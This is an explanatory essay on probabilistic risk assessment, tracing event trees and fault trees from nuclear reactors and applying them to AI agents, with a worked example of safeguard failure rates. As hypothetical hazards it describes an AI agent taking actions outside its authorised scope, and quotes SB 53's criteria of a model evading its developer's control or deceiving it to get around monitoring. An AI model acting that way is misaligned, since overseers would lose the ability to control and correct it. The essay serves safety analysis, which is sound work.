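# Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Catastrophic AI Failures, with Credit for Recovery and Mitigation

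## What a probabilistic risk assessment calculates

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing the accidents a system could suffer and estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Engineers developed it for nuclear power stations in the 1970s, when they had no record of reactor meltdowns from which to calculate a frequency. They split the accident into smaller events they had some data on, such as a pipe bursting or a pump failing to start, and used that data to estimate how often the whole sequence would occur. Researchers are now trying to do something similar for AI systems, whose worst outcomes also have little or no precedent.

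### Risk as three questions

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two engineering consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers for any one accident form a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

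$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

where *N* is the number of scenarios on the list. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors, still explains the method to the public through the same questions, in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to express risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. They thought it misleading to shorten the definition to "probability times consequence", as people often do. In an invented example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths have the same product, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. An average taken from the curve doesn't show how likely the rare disasters are. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*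 that an average is therefore not enough for a decision-maker who cares more about the extremes than about the typical year.

Kaplan and Garrick also separated risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, and the risk it poses depends on the safeguards against it. More safeguards reduce the risk, but never to zero. Their example is the ocean, a hazard that poses a large risk to someone crossing in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on a liner.

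Any list of scenarios is open to the objection that it leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category for all the scenarios the analysts have not thought of. They proposed estimating its probability like any other, using as evidence the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. This makes the list formally complete, but it does not identify the missing scenarios. For a young technology, the absence of such events is also weak evidence because the track record is short.

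### Event trees, fault trees and end states

Analysts work out what can go wrong by drawing diagrams such as event trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event, the first departure from normal operation, and runs forward in time, splitting at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works or fails. The NRC's glossary of risk terms gives the example of a parachute jump, where the jump is the initiating event. If the main parachute opens, the jumper floats to the ground. If it fails, the path continues to the reserve parachute, which also either opens or fails. Each path finishes in an end state, here a safe landing or a casualty.

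The event tree shows that the reserve might fail but not why. To find the causes, the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backward. Suppose the failure is "the reserve does not open". Either a torn canopy or a failure to release the reserve would be enough to cause this, so the tree joins them with an OR. The reserve is not released only if the jumper does not pull the handle *and* the automatic opener does not fire, so the tree joins those two causes with an AND. The analyst keeps splitting causes until reaching ones for which failure data exist, which the NRC calls basic events.

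A reactor assessment has the same structure at a much larger scale. The event tree starts with a failure such as a broken pipe, each branching point represents a system that the plant needs in response, and each of those systems has its own fault tree. As the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains, the paths end either in safe recovery or in core damage, meaning severe overheating of the fuel. An assessment that stops there is a Level 1 PRA. Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material from the plant, and Level 3 to injuries and contaminated land. Uncertainty grows with each level, because engineers know much more about how a plant's protective systems behave than about which way the wind will blow during a release. A figure for "the risk of an accident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which end state it refers to.

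### Frequency, probability and two kinds of uncertainty

A frequency is a count of events over some interval or number of trials. Analysts usually give initiating events as frequencies, such as 20 a year. A frequency of this kind can be larger than one, while a probability lies between zero and one. In an event tree, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path.

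Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability. They defined a frequency as the result of repeated trials, which can be measured at least in principle, and a probability as a number for how confident someone is. They gave this confidence a scale using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a blindfolded person would have of drawing number 632 or lower. The same scale applies to a horse race that will happen only once, so an analyst can put a probability on an accident that has never occurred. Kaplan and Garrick added that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. In practice experts often disagree, and Paté-Cornell treats combining their opinions as a separate problem.

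Most of the probabilities in a tree are conditional: they hold given that certain other events have already happened. The rule for combining them is

$$p(A \text{ and } B) = p(A) \times p(B \text{ given } A)$$

The second factor is easy to get wrong. Suppose a tired worker packed both parachutes. The reserve may have an excellent record over all jumps but a poor one over the jumps on which the main parachute failed, and the tree should use the poor one. Analysts who use the overall record assume, perhaps without noticing, that the two failures are independent.

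Conditional probabilities are also useful after a real incident. The NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* defines conditional core damage probability as the probability that a reactor reaches core damage given an initiating event and any equipment failures that followed it. The corresponding quantity for other technologies is the conditional probability of a severe outcome.

Some of the uncertainty in an assessment comes from chance (aleatory uncertainty) and some from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a probability of one in six, and only the result of the next throw is uncertain. If the die may be loaded, the probabilities of the faces are uncertain too. A thousand throws would largely settle whether the die is loaded, but the result of the next throw would still be uncertain.

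A careful assessment therefore gives a range for each frequency. For example, it might give 90 percent confidence that an accident happens no more often than some stated rate. Two teams can publish the same central estimate even when one has decades of records and the other has a few expert guesses. Readers can tell the two estimates apart by the width of their ranges.

### Prevention, recovery and mitigation

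Safeguards act at different points along a path, and the NRC's glossary divides them mainly by whether they act before or after core damage begins. Prevention keeps the accident from getting that far. Mitigation reduces the harm afterwards, for example by filtering radioactive material before it escapes, so successful mitigation implies that core damage occurred. For the parachutist, careful packing is prevention. A medical crew at the landing site is mitigation because it can't affect the fall but may save the jumper's life.

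A recovery action comes after something has gone wrong but before that line. For example, if the main parachute opens with its lines twisted, the jumper may kick until they unwind and the canopy fills. This restores the lost function, and the path ends in a safe landing. Recovery, unlike careful packing, depends heavily on time, because a jumper who could untwist the lines from high up may not have time to do so close to the ground.

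Prevention and recovery both make the bad end state less frequent. Mitigation mostly reduces the damage, *x* in the triplet, and has little effect on that frequency. But if the analyst defines the severe outcome by the amount of harm, such as deaths above a certain number, good mitigation can also make that outcome less frequent by keeping some accidents below the threshold.

Analysts "take credit" for a measure when they lower the estimated risk because of it. If they take no credit for recovery in the parachute tree, they count every twisted canopy as a failed one and overestimate the risk. Full credit would assume that every jumper untwists the lines in time, which is surely too generous. The right amount is somewhere in between, and analysts need evidence to set it, which is hard to get for things people do under pressure in rare situations.

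### From the Reactor Safety Study to Three Mile Island

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, wanted the first large assessment to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. NRC historian Thomas Wellock tells the story in the agency's history *The Reactor Safety Study*. By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees that engineers could apply to reactors, and Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the AEC staff led a three-year, $3 million project to do so. Before the project began, Stephen Hanauer of the AEC wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The project produced the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number.

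Strong criticism of the calculations led the NRC to appoint an outside review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. However, they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they believed that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated", partly because the data were thin and partly because Rasmussen's team had been unable to quantify failures that share a cause.

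The errors also ran in both directions. Poor treatment of shared causes probably made the estimates too low. But the team had taken no credit for operators' ability to adapt during an accident, as operators had done at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and Lewis and colleagues considered this a major reason why the estimates might be too high. They had no way to weigh one error against the other. Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melt was much rarer than experience alone could show. In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

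The NRC accepted the review and withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. Two months later, in March 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which Rasmussen's team had named as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect that finding.

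The accident was good evidence for the study's account of how a reactor would fail, but much weaker evidence of how often, since a single event fits a wide range of frequencies. It still revived the method. Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and in 1979 the NRC set up a programme to search plant incidents for precursors, events that would have become severe accidents if further safeguards had failed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's later development through aerospace, where fault trees had been used before the reactor study, and the chemical process industry.

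### Why AI developers and regulators want such estimates

Much of the current evidence about dangerous AI comes from capability tests, in which evaluators give a model tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and record which ones it completes. Many developers have committed to stronger protections once a model passes a threshold on these tests. Jackson and colleagues point out that the tests show whether a capability exists, but not how likely or severe any resulting harm would be. They describe capabilities as sources of risk, which is close to what Kaplan and Garrick meant by a hazard.

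Suppose an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, starts an action outside its authorised scope. A capability test can show that the agent is able to complete the action, but not how often in a year it would start one, whether a permission check would block it, whether an operator who saw an alert could stop it in time, or how much of the damage a backup would undo. Two companies could run the same model with the same test score and face very different risks if only one has the permission check and the backup.

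Regulators have similar reasons to want numbers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for some assessment of severe risks, but Jackson and colleagues find that these documents leave the methods largely undefined. Without an estimate of likelihood and harm, it is hard to judge whether a safeguard is sufficient or to compare the risks from different systems.

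It is much less certain whether PRA can supply that estimate. The classical method assumes that analysts can specify most of the ways a system might fail before it does, and Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor fit for language models in open-ended settings unless it is substantially adapted. The trees may still be useful where the numbers are weak. Lewis and colleagues recommended drawing them even without adequate data, to map out the possible accident sequences, and advised against pressing analysts to quantify what they could not. Jackson and colleagues similarly think that, for AI, building the risk model exposes hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence before anyone assigns probabilities.

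## Choosing the severe outcome, the initiating events and the scenarios

Before drawing any trees, analysts have to decide which outcome's frequency they will estimate. For reactors this is mostly settled, because most assessments stop at core damage, which is a physical state of the fuel. AI has no equivalent, so analysts have to define the severe outcome by the harm it does. If one analyst counts a week without card payments as a catastrophe and another doesn't, their estimates will differ even if they agree about everything that leads up to the outage.

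### Defining the severe outcome

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, contains a definition of catastrophic risk that shows what such a definition can settle. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025). The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

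- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The numerical thresholds are enough to classify many incidents. An incident with 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries qualifies because the combined total is 55 people, while one with 40 injuries and $900 million in damage does not. The casualty threshold is a choice, and an earlier draft of the bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

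The words are harder to apply because the law does not define several key phrases. Suppose an AI agent misreads its permissions and wipes a billing system that 300 companies use, and each company loses $5 million, for a total of $1.5 billion. One analyst might call this a single incident and another might call it 300. They might also disagree about whether an agent that made a mistake "evaded control", and whether it materially contributed to losses that the companies could have avoided by keeping backups.

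Analysts who borrow the definition for a PRA also need to change it. "Foreseeable and material" is a judgement about likelihood, which the event tree is supposed to calculate, so it should not be part of the end state. The conditions on the model's conduct describe the path to the harm. They make sense in a law about what developers are responsible for, but a company that wants to know how often it might lose $1 billion would probably drop them.

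For the agent that starts an action outside its authorised scope, a workable definition of the severe outcome might be that one such action, together with everything it sets off in the next 30 days, causes more than $1 billion in losses or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Only harm that would not have happened without the action counts. A simple way to test the definition is to have two analysts classify the same ten cases separately, then rewrite it wherever they disagree.

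Any cut-off excludes events that fall just short of it, such as a $990 million loss when the threshold is $1 billion. SB 53 partly addresses this with a second category, the critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state within 15 days. This category includes a loss of control that injures even one person. It also includes some cases without injury, such as when a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Analysts should record such cases as possible precursors to the severe outcome.

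### Choosing the unit

Suppose a company's agents start 20 out-of-scope actions a year. If the company has 1,000 agents, that is one action per agent every 50 years. If the agents complete two million runs a year, where a run is one task from start to finish, that is also one action per 100,000 runs. The company's sales team would probably quote the rate per run and a critic would quote the yearly total, but both describe the same 20 actions.

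The choice between the rate per run and the yearly total matters more as use grows. If the company expands to 20 million runs a year and the agents get no safer, the rate per run stays the same but the yearly total rises to 200. The rate per run is better for comparing two versions of an agent, but the people who might be harmed care about the yearly total. Aviation has the same issue. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites a requirement that catastrophic failures have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. For an imaginary fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, this would still allow one such failure every 20 years on average.

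A rate per run can also mislead because some runs are riskier than others. Tidying a spreadsheet and changing access rights on a live database each count as one run, so a company can lower its rate just by giving the agents more spreadsheets to tidy.

Analysts also need to define the period and the system that an assessment covers. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to record a time frame, such as one year or five, and to state whether they are assessing a single build of a model or a product series, including future versions. A one percent chance per year is nearly five percent over five years if nothing changes, but a product series will almost certainly change in that time.

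### Finding initiating events

Analysts must be able to count initiating events. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the website for the method that Wisakanto and colleagues developed, gives these examples: a hostile user getting past a model's restrictions, further training that changes the model's behaviour, a mistake about important information, and a sudden jump in capabilities. Mistakes are easy enough to count. But a jump in capabilities may happen once and then change the frequency of many other events, so it is probably better to treat it as a reason to redo the assessment.

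An analyst can start with past incidents. Public databases can suggest kinds of failure the analyst had not considered, but they are a poor guide to how common each kind is. Participants at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper pointed out that developers tend to publicise successes rather than failures, that incident records often omit which tools or capabilities the AI system used, and that it can be hard to tell whether the system or a person was responsible. A company's own logs are more detailed. For example, a permission check can record every action it blocks, but it has no record of which out-of-scope actions it wrongly allowed.

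Analysts can also work backward from the severe outcome, a method they can use even if nothing has gone wrong before. To lose $1 billion, the company in the example would need to lose a system that many customers depend on and then fail to restore it. The analysts would ask which systems are that important, which agents can reach them, and how other agents might gain access. They could find an event that is not in the logs, such as an administrator giving an agent the wrong credentials. However, they can only work backward from outcomes they have thought of.

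A structured "what if" review starts from the design instead. The best-known version is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, from the chemical industry. A team goes through the plant one part at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each part's intended function. For a pipe, they consider no flow, too much flow and flow in the wrong direction. For the step "the agent carries out an approved action", they would consider that the agent could do nothing, repeat the action a thousand times, apply it to the wrong account, or carry it out after someone has withdrawn approval.

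This works well for the software around a model, such as its tools, permissions and approval steps, because engineers designed those parts and know what each should do. It works much less well for the model itself, because nobody can yet divide a neural network into components with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast AI models with a power grid, which engineers can divide this way into generators, transformers and breakers.

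The searches produce a long list with many near-duplicates. Analysts shorten it by grouping events that require the same safeguards, since one event tree can then cover the whole group. For example, the group "the agent starts an action outside its scope" covers both an agent that misread its instructions and one that followed a malicious instruction in a document. If one of these causes also makes a safeguard less likely to work, it needs a separate tree. Some published models of AI-enabled attacks select representative combinations of actor, target and method instead of grouping events.

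### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework to make the search more systematic for general-purpose AI. Assessors go through the system's characteristics, or "aspects", in four groups:

- capabilities, such as planning or using software tools
- domain knowledge of risky subjects, such as cybersecurity or biology
- affordances, meaning the access and conditions the system operates with, such as its permissions and speed
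- impact domains, where the harm ends up: individuals, society or the biosphere

For each aspect, the assessors hold the others fixed, imagine this one at the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody wanted, and from incompetence, where it fails at something people did want. The two can combine, as when an agent misunderstands which files to delete and efficiently deletes the wrong ones. More thorough assessments also look at pairs of aspects.

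Assessors next trace pathways between the system and the harm. In the example, they might work forward from the agent's ability to use tools, through an out-of-scope command, a failed permission check and the deletion of a billing system, to businesses that cannot take payments. Working backward from the lost payments, they might notice that an agent could also cause this harm by locking every account. If a pathway turns up in only one direction, the analysis in the other direction is incomplete.

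Assessors then give each scenario a severity and a likelihood. Severity has six levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic", which Wisakanto and colleagues define by deaths, economic damage and other kinds of harm. Likelihood has nine levels. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10 within the chosen time frame, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. To choose a likelihood, assessors split the scenario into steps and estimate each one given the steps before it. A simplified example from the paper is:

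$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misused})$$

Test results can inform these steps. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, assessors use this rate as partial evidence and adjust it for differences between the test and real use. When a team does the assessment, members make estimates separately, discuss the reasons for any large differences, and record the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

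A standard table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and the highest overall. It comes with a count of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log of every scenario with the reasoning behind it.

The main advantage of the bands is that people can use them honestly. An expert who could not defend a probability of 0.03 percent may still be able to defend "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000". The bands also make it practical to cover many scenarios roughly, which Wisakanto and colleagues prefer to covering a few precisely. They argue that answering the right question, even in a mediocre way, is often more useful than answering the wrong one very well.

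But the bands lose information that a PRA needs. Suppose one band runs from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A safeguard that cuts the probability from one in 1,100 to one in 9,000 leaves the scenario in the same band, while a trivial cut from one in 990 to one in 1,010 moves it down a level. The severity bands are even wider. By the paper's formula, the upper limit of level 5 is about 144 times that of level 4.

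Bands also cannot be added up. Ten separate scenarios with odds of one in 2,000 each have a combined probability of about one in 200, which belongs in a higher band. Because the report card takes the maximum, it gives the same result for all ten as for one. The count of scenarios would show that there are ten, but working out the total would still require numerical estimates. I think the bands are reasonable for deciding which scenarios deserve more attention, but poor for estimating the total risk.

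It is also unclear how well the framework works in practice. The tool is an alpha-version spreadsheet, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future work to study how consistent it is and how well it covers hazards. They acknowledge that its examples could anchor assessors on familiar risks, and that different teams may not reproduce each other's estimates.

### The scenarios that nobody listed

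Even a careful search will miss scenarios. This problem is manageable for a reactor because the design is fixed, engineers know the parts, and fuel can overheat in only a limited number of ways. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI has no such limits, because people use it for open-ended tasks in settings its developers did not plan for. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

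If *f_i* is the frequency of severe outcomes from listed scenario *i*, the total frequency is

$$F = \sum_i f_i + f_{\text{other}}$$

where the last term covers everything missing from the list. It cannot be negative, so the sum over listed scenarios is a lower bound on the total. This assumes that analysts have not overestimated the listed scenarios or counted any twice. Double counting is a real danger here, because Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap.

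Workshop participants thought that many current methods produce lower bounds for this reason. Jackson and colleagues consider these bounds useful for finding the most important pathways or comparing safeguards, but less suitable for showing that a system is safe enough. An incomplete list of scenarios can also distort the comparisons. It will tend to undervalue a backup, which can limit the damage from unlisted scenarios, relative to a filter for one kind of command, which may not.

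One remedy is to estimate the missing term. This is the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, and in Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as linked conditional probabilities, analysts call it a leak. It is the probability λ that the outcome occurs when none of the listed causes produces it. If the causes act independently and *p_i* is the probability that cause *i* produces the outcome, then

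$$P(\text{outcome}) = 1 - (1 - \lambda)\prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

which is close to λ plus the sum of the *p_i* when they are all small.

λ is hard to choose because the record contains no severe outcomes. After *T* years without an event, the frequency could still be as high as about 3/*T* a year at 95 percent confidence, so three years without an event are compatible with a frequency of one a year. Showing that unlisted causes produce a severe outcome less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of records. Three thousand companies could collect these in a year, but only if their agents were similar and faced similar conditions. Much of the record would also stop being relevant once the companies switched to a new model.

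Incident review gives better evidence, because minor events are more common than severe ones. Suppose the company's analysts compare the year's 20 out-of-scope actions with a list they wrote beforehand, and three match nothing on it. If all 20 were equally likely to end severely, the true risk would be about 1.2 times the listed risk. But the company has no safeguards designed for the three unlisted actions, so they may be more likely to end severely. If each were ten times as likely to do so as a listed action, the true risk would be about 2.8 times the listed risk, and most of it would come from unlisted scenarios. This estimate omits scenarios that were too rare to appear in the year's logs or that nobody detected, but it replaces a guess of zero with a number the company can update each year.

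Under a screening rule, analysts drop scenarios below a stated frequency or level of harm, and record the rule and what they dropped. The record lets readers put an upper limit on the risk from these deliberate omissions, though it doesn't help find scenarios the analysts missed. The limit can be large. For example, 10,000 dropped scenarios, each with a frequency just under one in ten million a year, could have a combined frequency of almost one in 1,000 a year.

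Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to discard a scenario when good evidence suggests that the model lacks a necessary capability, but they warn that failing to demonstrate a capability in tests does not prove it is absent. It is safer to discard a scenario because the agent has no access to anything that could cause $1 billion in losses, provided someone rechecks this whenever the agent's permissions change.

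Analysts can take the same idea further by listing every action the agent can take through its tools, regardless of the reason. This list may be finite even if the possible reasons are too many to list. Analysts then have to estimate how often each action happens and whether the safeguards work equally well for every reason behind it, including reasons they haven't identified. This approach suits an agent with a dozen fixed tools, but it is much less useful for an agent that can write and run its own code, because its possible actions are almost as varied as the ways it might go wrong.

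## Building and calculating the trees

With the severe outcome and the initiating event defined, analysts can draw an event tree for the agent that starts an action outside its authorised scope. The company in the example has four safeguards:

- an automated monitor, which checks the agent's actions and can halt them
- containment, the restrictions that keep an action inside the agent's own workspace
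- a response team, which can shut the agent down and revoke its access
- the affected parties, such as customers who can switch to a backup supplier

Shutting the agent down is a recovery action, and switching to a backup supplier is mitigation. The company's numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and estimating them for a real company is a separate and harder job. Out-of-scope actions start 20 times a year. The monitor fails to stop them with probability 0.1, containment fails with probability 0.05, the response team acts too late with probability 0.2, and the affected parties fail to limit the damage with probability 0.1.

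### Drawing the event tree

Analysts put the safeguards in the order they would be needed during the accident. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events Handbook* (2010) contains checklists for reviewing this step, and several of the checks also apply to AI. Reviewers check whether the initiating event immediately disables a safeguard. If the out-of-scope action is turning off the monitor's logs, the monitor has already failed, so this event needs its own tree. For human actions, reviewers check how much time people have and what information they would see.

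The company should also check that each successful path ends in a stable state. An agent that has run into a restriction but still has its credentials is not in a stable state, because it may try again. The company should count containment as successful only if the agent also stops.

Four safeguards that each work or fail could produce 16 paths. This tree needs only five, because once one safeguard has worked the later ones have nothing left to do. The analyst labels the end of each path and multiplies along it:

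| Path | Calculation | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor halts the action | 20 × 0.9 | 18 | No harm |
| Monitor fails, containment holds | 20 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 1.9 | No harm |
| Monitor and containment fail, response team acts in time | 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.08 | No harm |
| Response team is also too late, affected parties limit the damage | 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.018 | Lesser harm |
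| All four safeguards fail | 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.002 | Severe outcome |

The five frequencies add up to 20 because every out-of-scope action ends in exactly one of the five end states. The probability of a severe outcome, given that an action has started, is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0001. At 20 actions a year, this gives 0.002 severe outcomes a year, or one every 500 years on average. The lesser-harm end state is nine times as frequent.

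Adding safeguards to the calculation can easily produce a very low estimate. Two more, each with a failure probability of 0.05, would reduce it to one severe outcome in 200,000 years. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, call probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious". In their view, such results generally show only that analysts have missed more likely ways for the accident to happen.

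### Why each probability depends on the earlier branches

As with the reserve parachute, each probability in the table has to describe the cases that actually reach that branch. Writing *M*, *C*, *R* and *A* for the failures of the monitor, containment, the response team and the affected parties, and *f* for the frequency of the initiating event, the frequency of the severe outcome is

$$F = f \times P(M) \times P(C \mid M) \times P(R \mid M, C) \times P(A \mid M, C, R)$$

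The example uses 0.05 for the second probability, which assumes that containment fails as often after the monitor has missed an action as it does in general. The company could test this by trying 1,000 out-of-scope actions in a test environment, with the monitor recording its verdicts but not halting anything. Suppose the monitor misses 100 of the actions and containment fails on 50. If the two safeguards fail independently, containment should fail on about five of the 100 actions the monitor missed. If it fails on 20 of them, the second probability should be 0.2, and the severe outcome happens 0.008 times a year instead of 0.002. Separate tests of the two safeguards would not show this difference, because each safeguard's overall failure rate is the same in both cases.

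The response team's failure probability is also easy to measure under the wrong conditions. A drill that starts with an alert from the monitor shows how fast the team is when the monitor has worked, but in the tree the team responds only after the monitor has failed, when there may have been no alert. The 0.2 has to be the probability that the team is too late when it learns of the problem some other way, perhaps from a customer's complaint.

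Successes on a path matter as well as earlier failures, because a success can rule out some explanations for a failure. Suppose a network outage would delay the response team and also prevent customers from reaching their backup supplier. Customers did reach the supplier on the lesser-harm path, so an outage cannot be why the team was late. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2011) describe how the NRC's PRA software handles this in *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8*. For each path, SAPHIRE finds the combinations of failures that would produce it and deletes those that contradict a success on the same path.

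### A fault tree for containment

The event tree contains a single number for containment. To see where the 0.05 comes from, the analyst draws a fault tree with "containment fails" at the top:

```
Containment fails (OR)
├── Wrong setting: 0.03
└── Escape through a flaw (AND)
    ├── Software flaw: 0.1
    └── Outbound block fails: 0.2
```

A wrong setting that gives the agent too much access is enough by itself to make containment fail. A flaw in the workspace software makes it fail only if the outbound block, which should stop connections to other systems, fails too.

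The analyst could split these causes further, for example by listing types of software flaw. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise stopping at the highest level for which data exist, as long as the parts below that level are not shared with other branches. They quote the maxim "too much detail, too much uncertainty". For example, if the company knows only how often it finds flaws of any kind, an analyst who lists ten types would have to guess the rate for each.

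Another of their ground rules is to avoid modelling human errors of commission, in which someone does something unforeseen, because the range of possible actions is almost unlimited. This is awkward for AI because an agent's out-of-scope action is much the same kind of failure. The example avoids the problem by counting these actions as initiating events, so analysts don't have to derive their frequency from the agent's inner workings. This doesn't help if the agent does something else unforeseen later in the accident, such as changing the containment settings.

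An AND gate needs both inputs, so analysts calculate its probability with the multiplication rule, P(A) × P(B | A). If the flaw and the failed block are independent, this gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the outbound block instead failed every time the flaw was present, the result would be 0.1, five times as high.

For an OR gate, which needs at least one input,

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

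The subtraction is necessary because the sum double-counts cases where both inputs occur. For containment, again assuming independence, the result is 0.03 + 0.02 − (0.03 × 0.02) = 0.0494, which is rounded up to 0.05 in the event tree.

### Minimal cut sets

Larger fault trees have many layers of gates, and working up through them one gate at a time gives wrong answers if the same failure appears in several places. Analysts therefore usually reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets first. A cut set is any combination of basic failures that causes the failure at the top, and it is minimal if every failure in it is needed. The containment tree's two minimal cut sets are the wrong setting alone, and the software flaw together with the failed block. The wrong setting together with the flaw would also defeat containment, but that pair is not minimal because the wrong setting is enough by itself.

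Analysts find these sets with Boolean algebra, writing OR as addition and AND as multiplication. With *S* for the wrong setting, *L* for the flaw and *B* for the failed block, containment fails when *S* + *LB* is true. Now suppose the wrong setting also turns off the outbound block. The block is then out of action if *B* or *S* occurs, and the expression becomes

$$S + L(B + S) = S + LB + LS = S + LB$$

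The term *LS* disappears because *S* already covers every case that *LS* does. The minimal cut sets and the probability are unchanged.

This simplification works only if the analyst uses the same name for the wrong setting in both places. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if one failure has two names, the software will treat it as two failures. The error is worst under an AND gate. If a single wrong setting with probability 0.03 could disable two safeguards, but the analyst entered it under two names, the software would calculate 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 instead of 0.03.

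The list of minimal cut sets is useful even if the probabilities are doubtful. In the example, it shows that one wrong setting can defeat containment, while a software flaw can do so only if something else also fails. Engineers can check each set against the design to confirm that it would cause the failure, and search past incidents for causes missing from the tree. Adding the probabilities helps them choose improvements. Halving the probability of a wrong setting would reduce containment's failure probability from about 0.05 to 0.035, while halving the probability of a flaw would reduce it only to 0.04.

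### The rare-event approximation

To get the probability of the failure at the top, analysts multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and usually add the results:

$$P(\text{top}) \approx \sum_j P(M_j), \qquad P(M_j) = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

where *M_j* is a minimal cut set and each *q* is the probability of one of its basic failures. This is the rare-event approximation. It leaves out the subtraction for cases in which several cut sets occur together, so the sum over a complete list of cut sets is never too low. For containment it gives 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, about 1.2 percent above the exact value of 0.0494. The frequency of the severe outcome would fall only from 0.002 to 0.00198 a year if the company used the exact value.

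According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the approximation is accurate to within about 10 percent when the basic failures have probabilities below 0.1. They recommend a more accurate method when the cut-set probabilities add up to more than 0.1. Pumps and valves usually meet these conditions, but AI safeguards may not. Suppose a filter could fail in four independent ways, each with probability 0.3. The approximation adds these to get 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. The exact answer is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76.

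SAPHIRE's default formula avoids impossible results:

$$P(\text{top}) \leq 1 - \prod_j \bigl(1 - P(M_j)\bigr)$$

This formula gives the exact probability if all the basic failures are independent and no two cut sets share one, as in the containment tree. Otherwise its result can be somewhat high. In an example from Smith and colleagues, where two cut sets share a basic failure, the simple sum is 0.11, this formula gives 0.107 and the exact probability is 0.096.

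The exact method adds the probabilities of the individual cut sets, subtracts those of every pair occurring together, adds back those of every group of three, and so on. The number of terms grows too quickly to use this method on a reactor model, which can have millions of cut sets, but SAPHIRE can apply it to up to about 50. A fault tree for one AI safeguard will probably have fewer cut sets than that, so there is little reason to accept the approximation's error.

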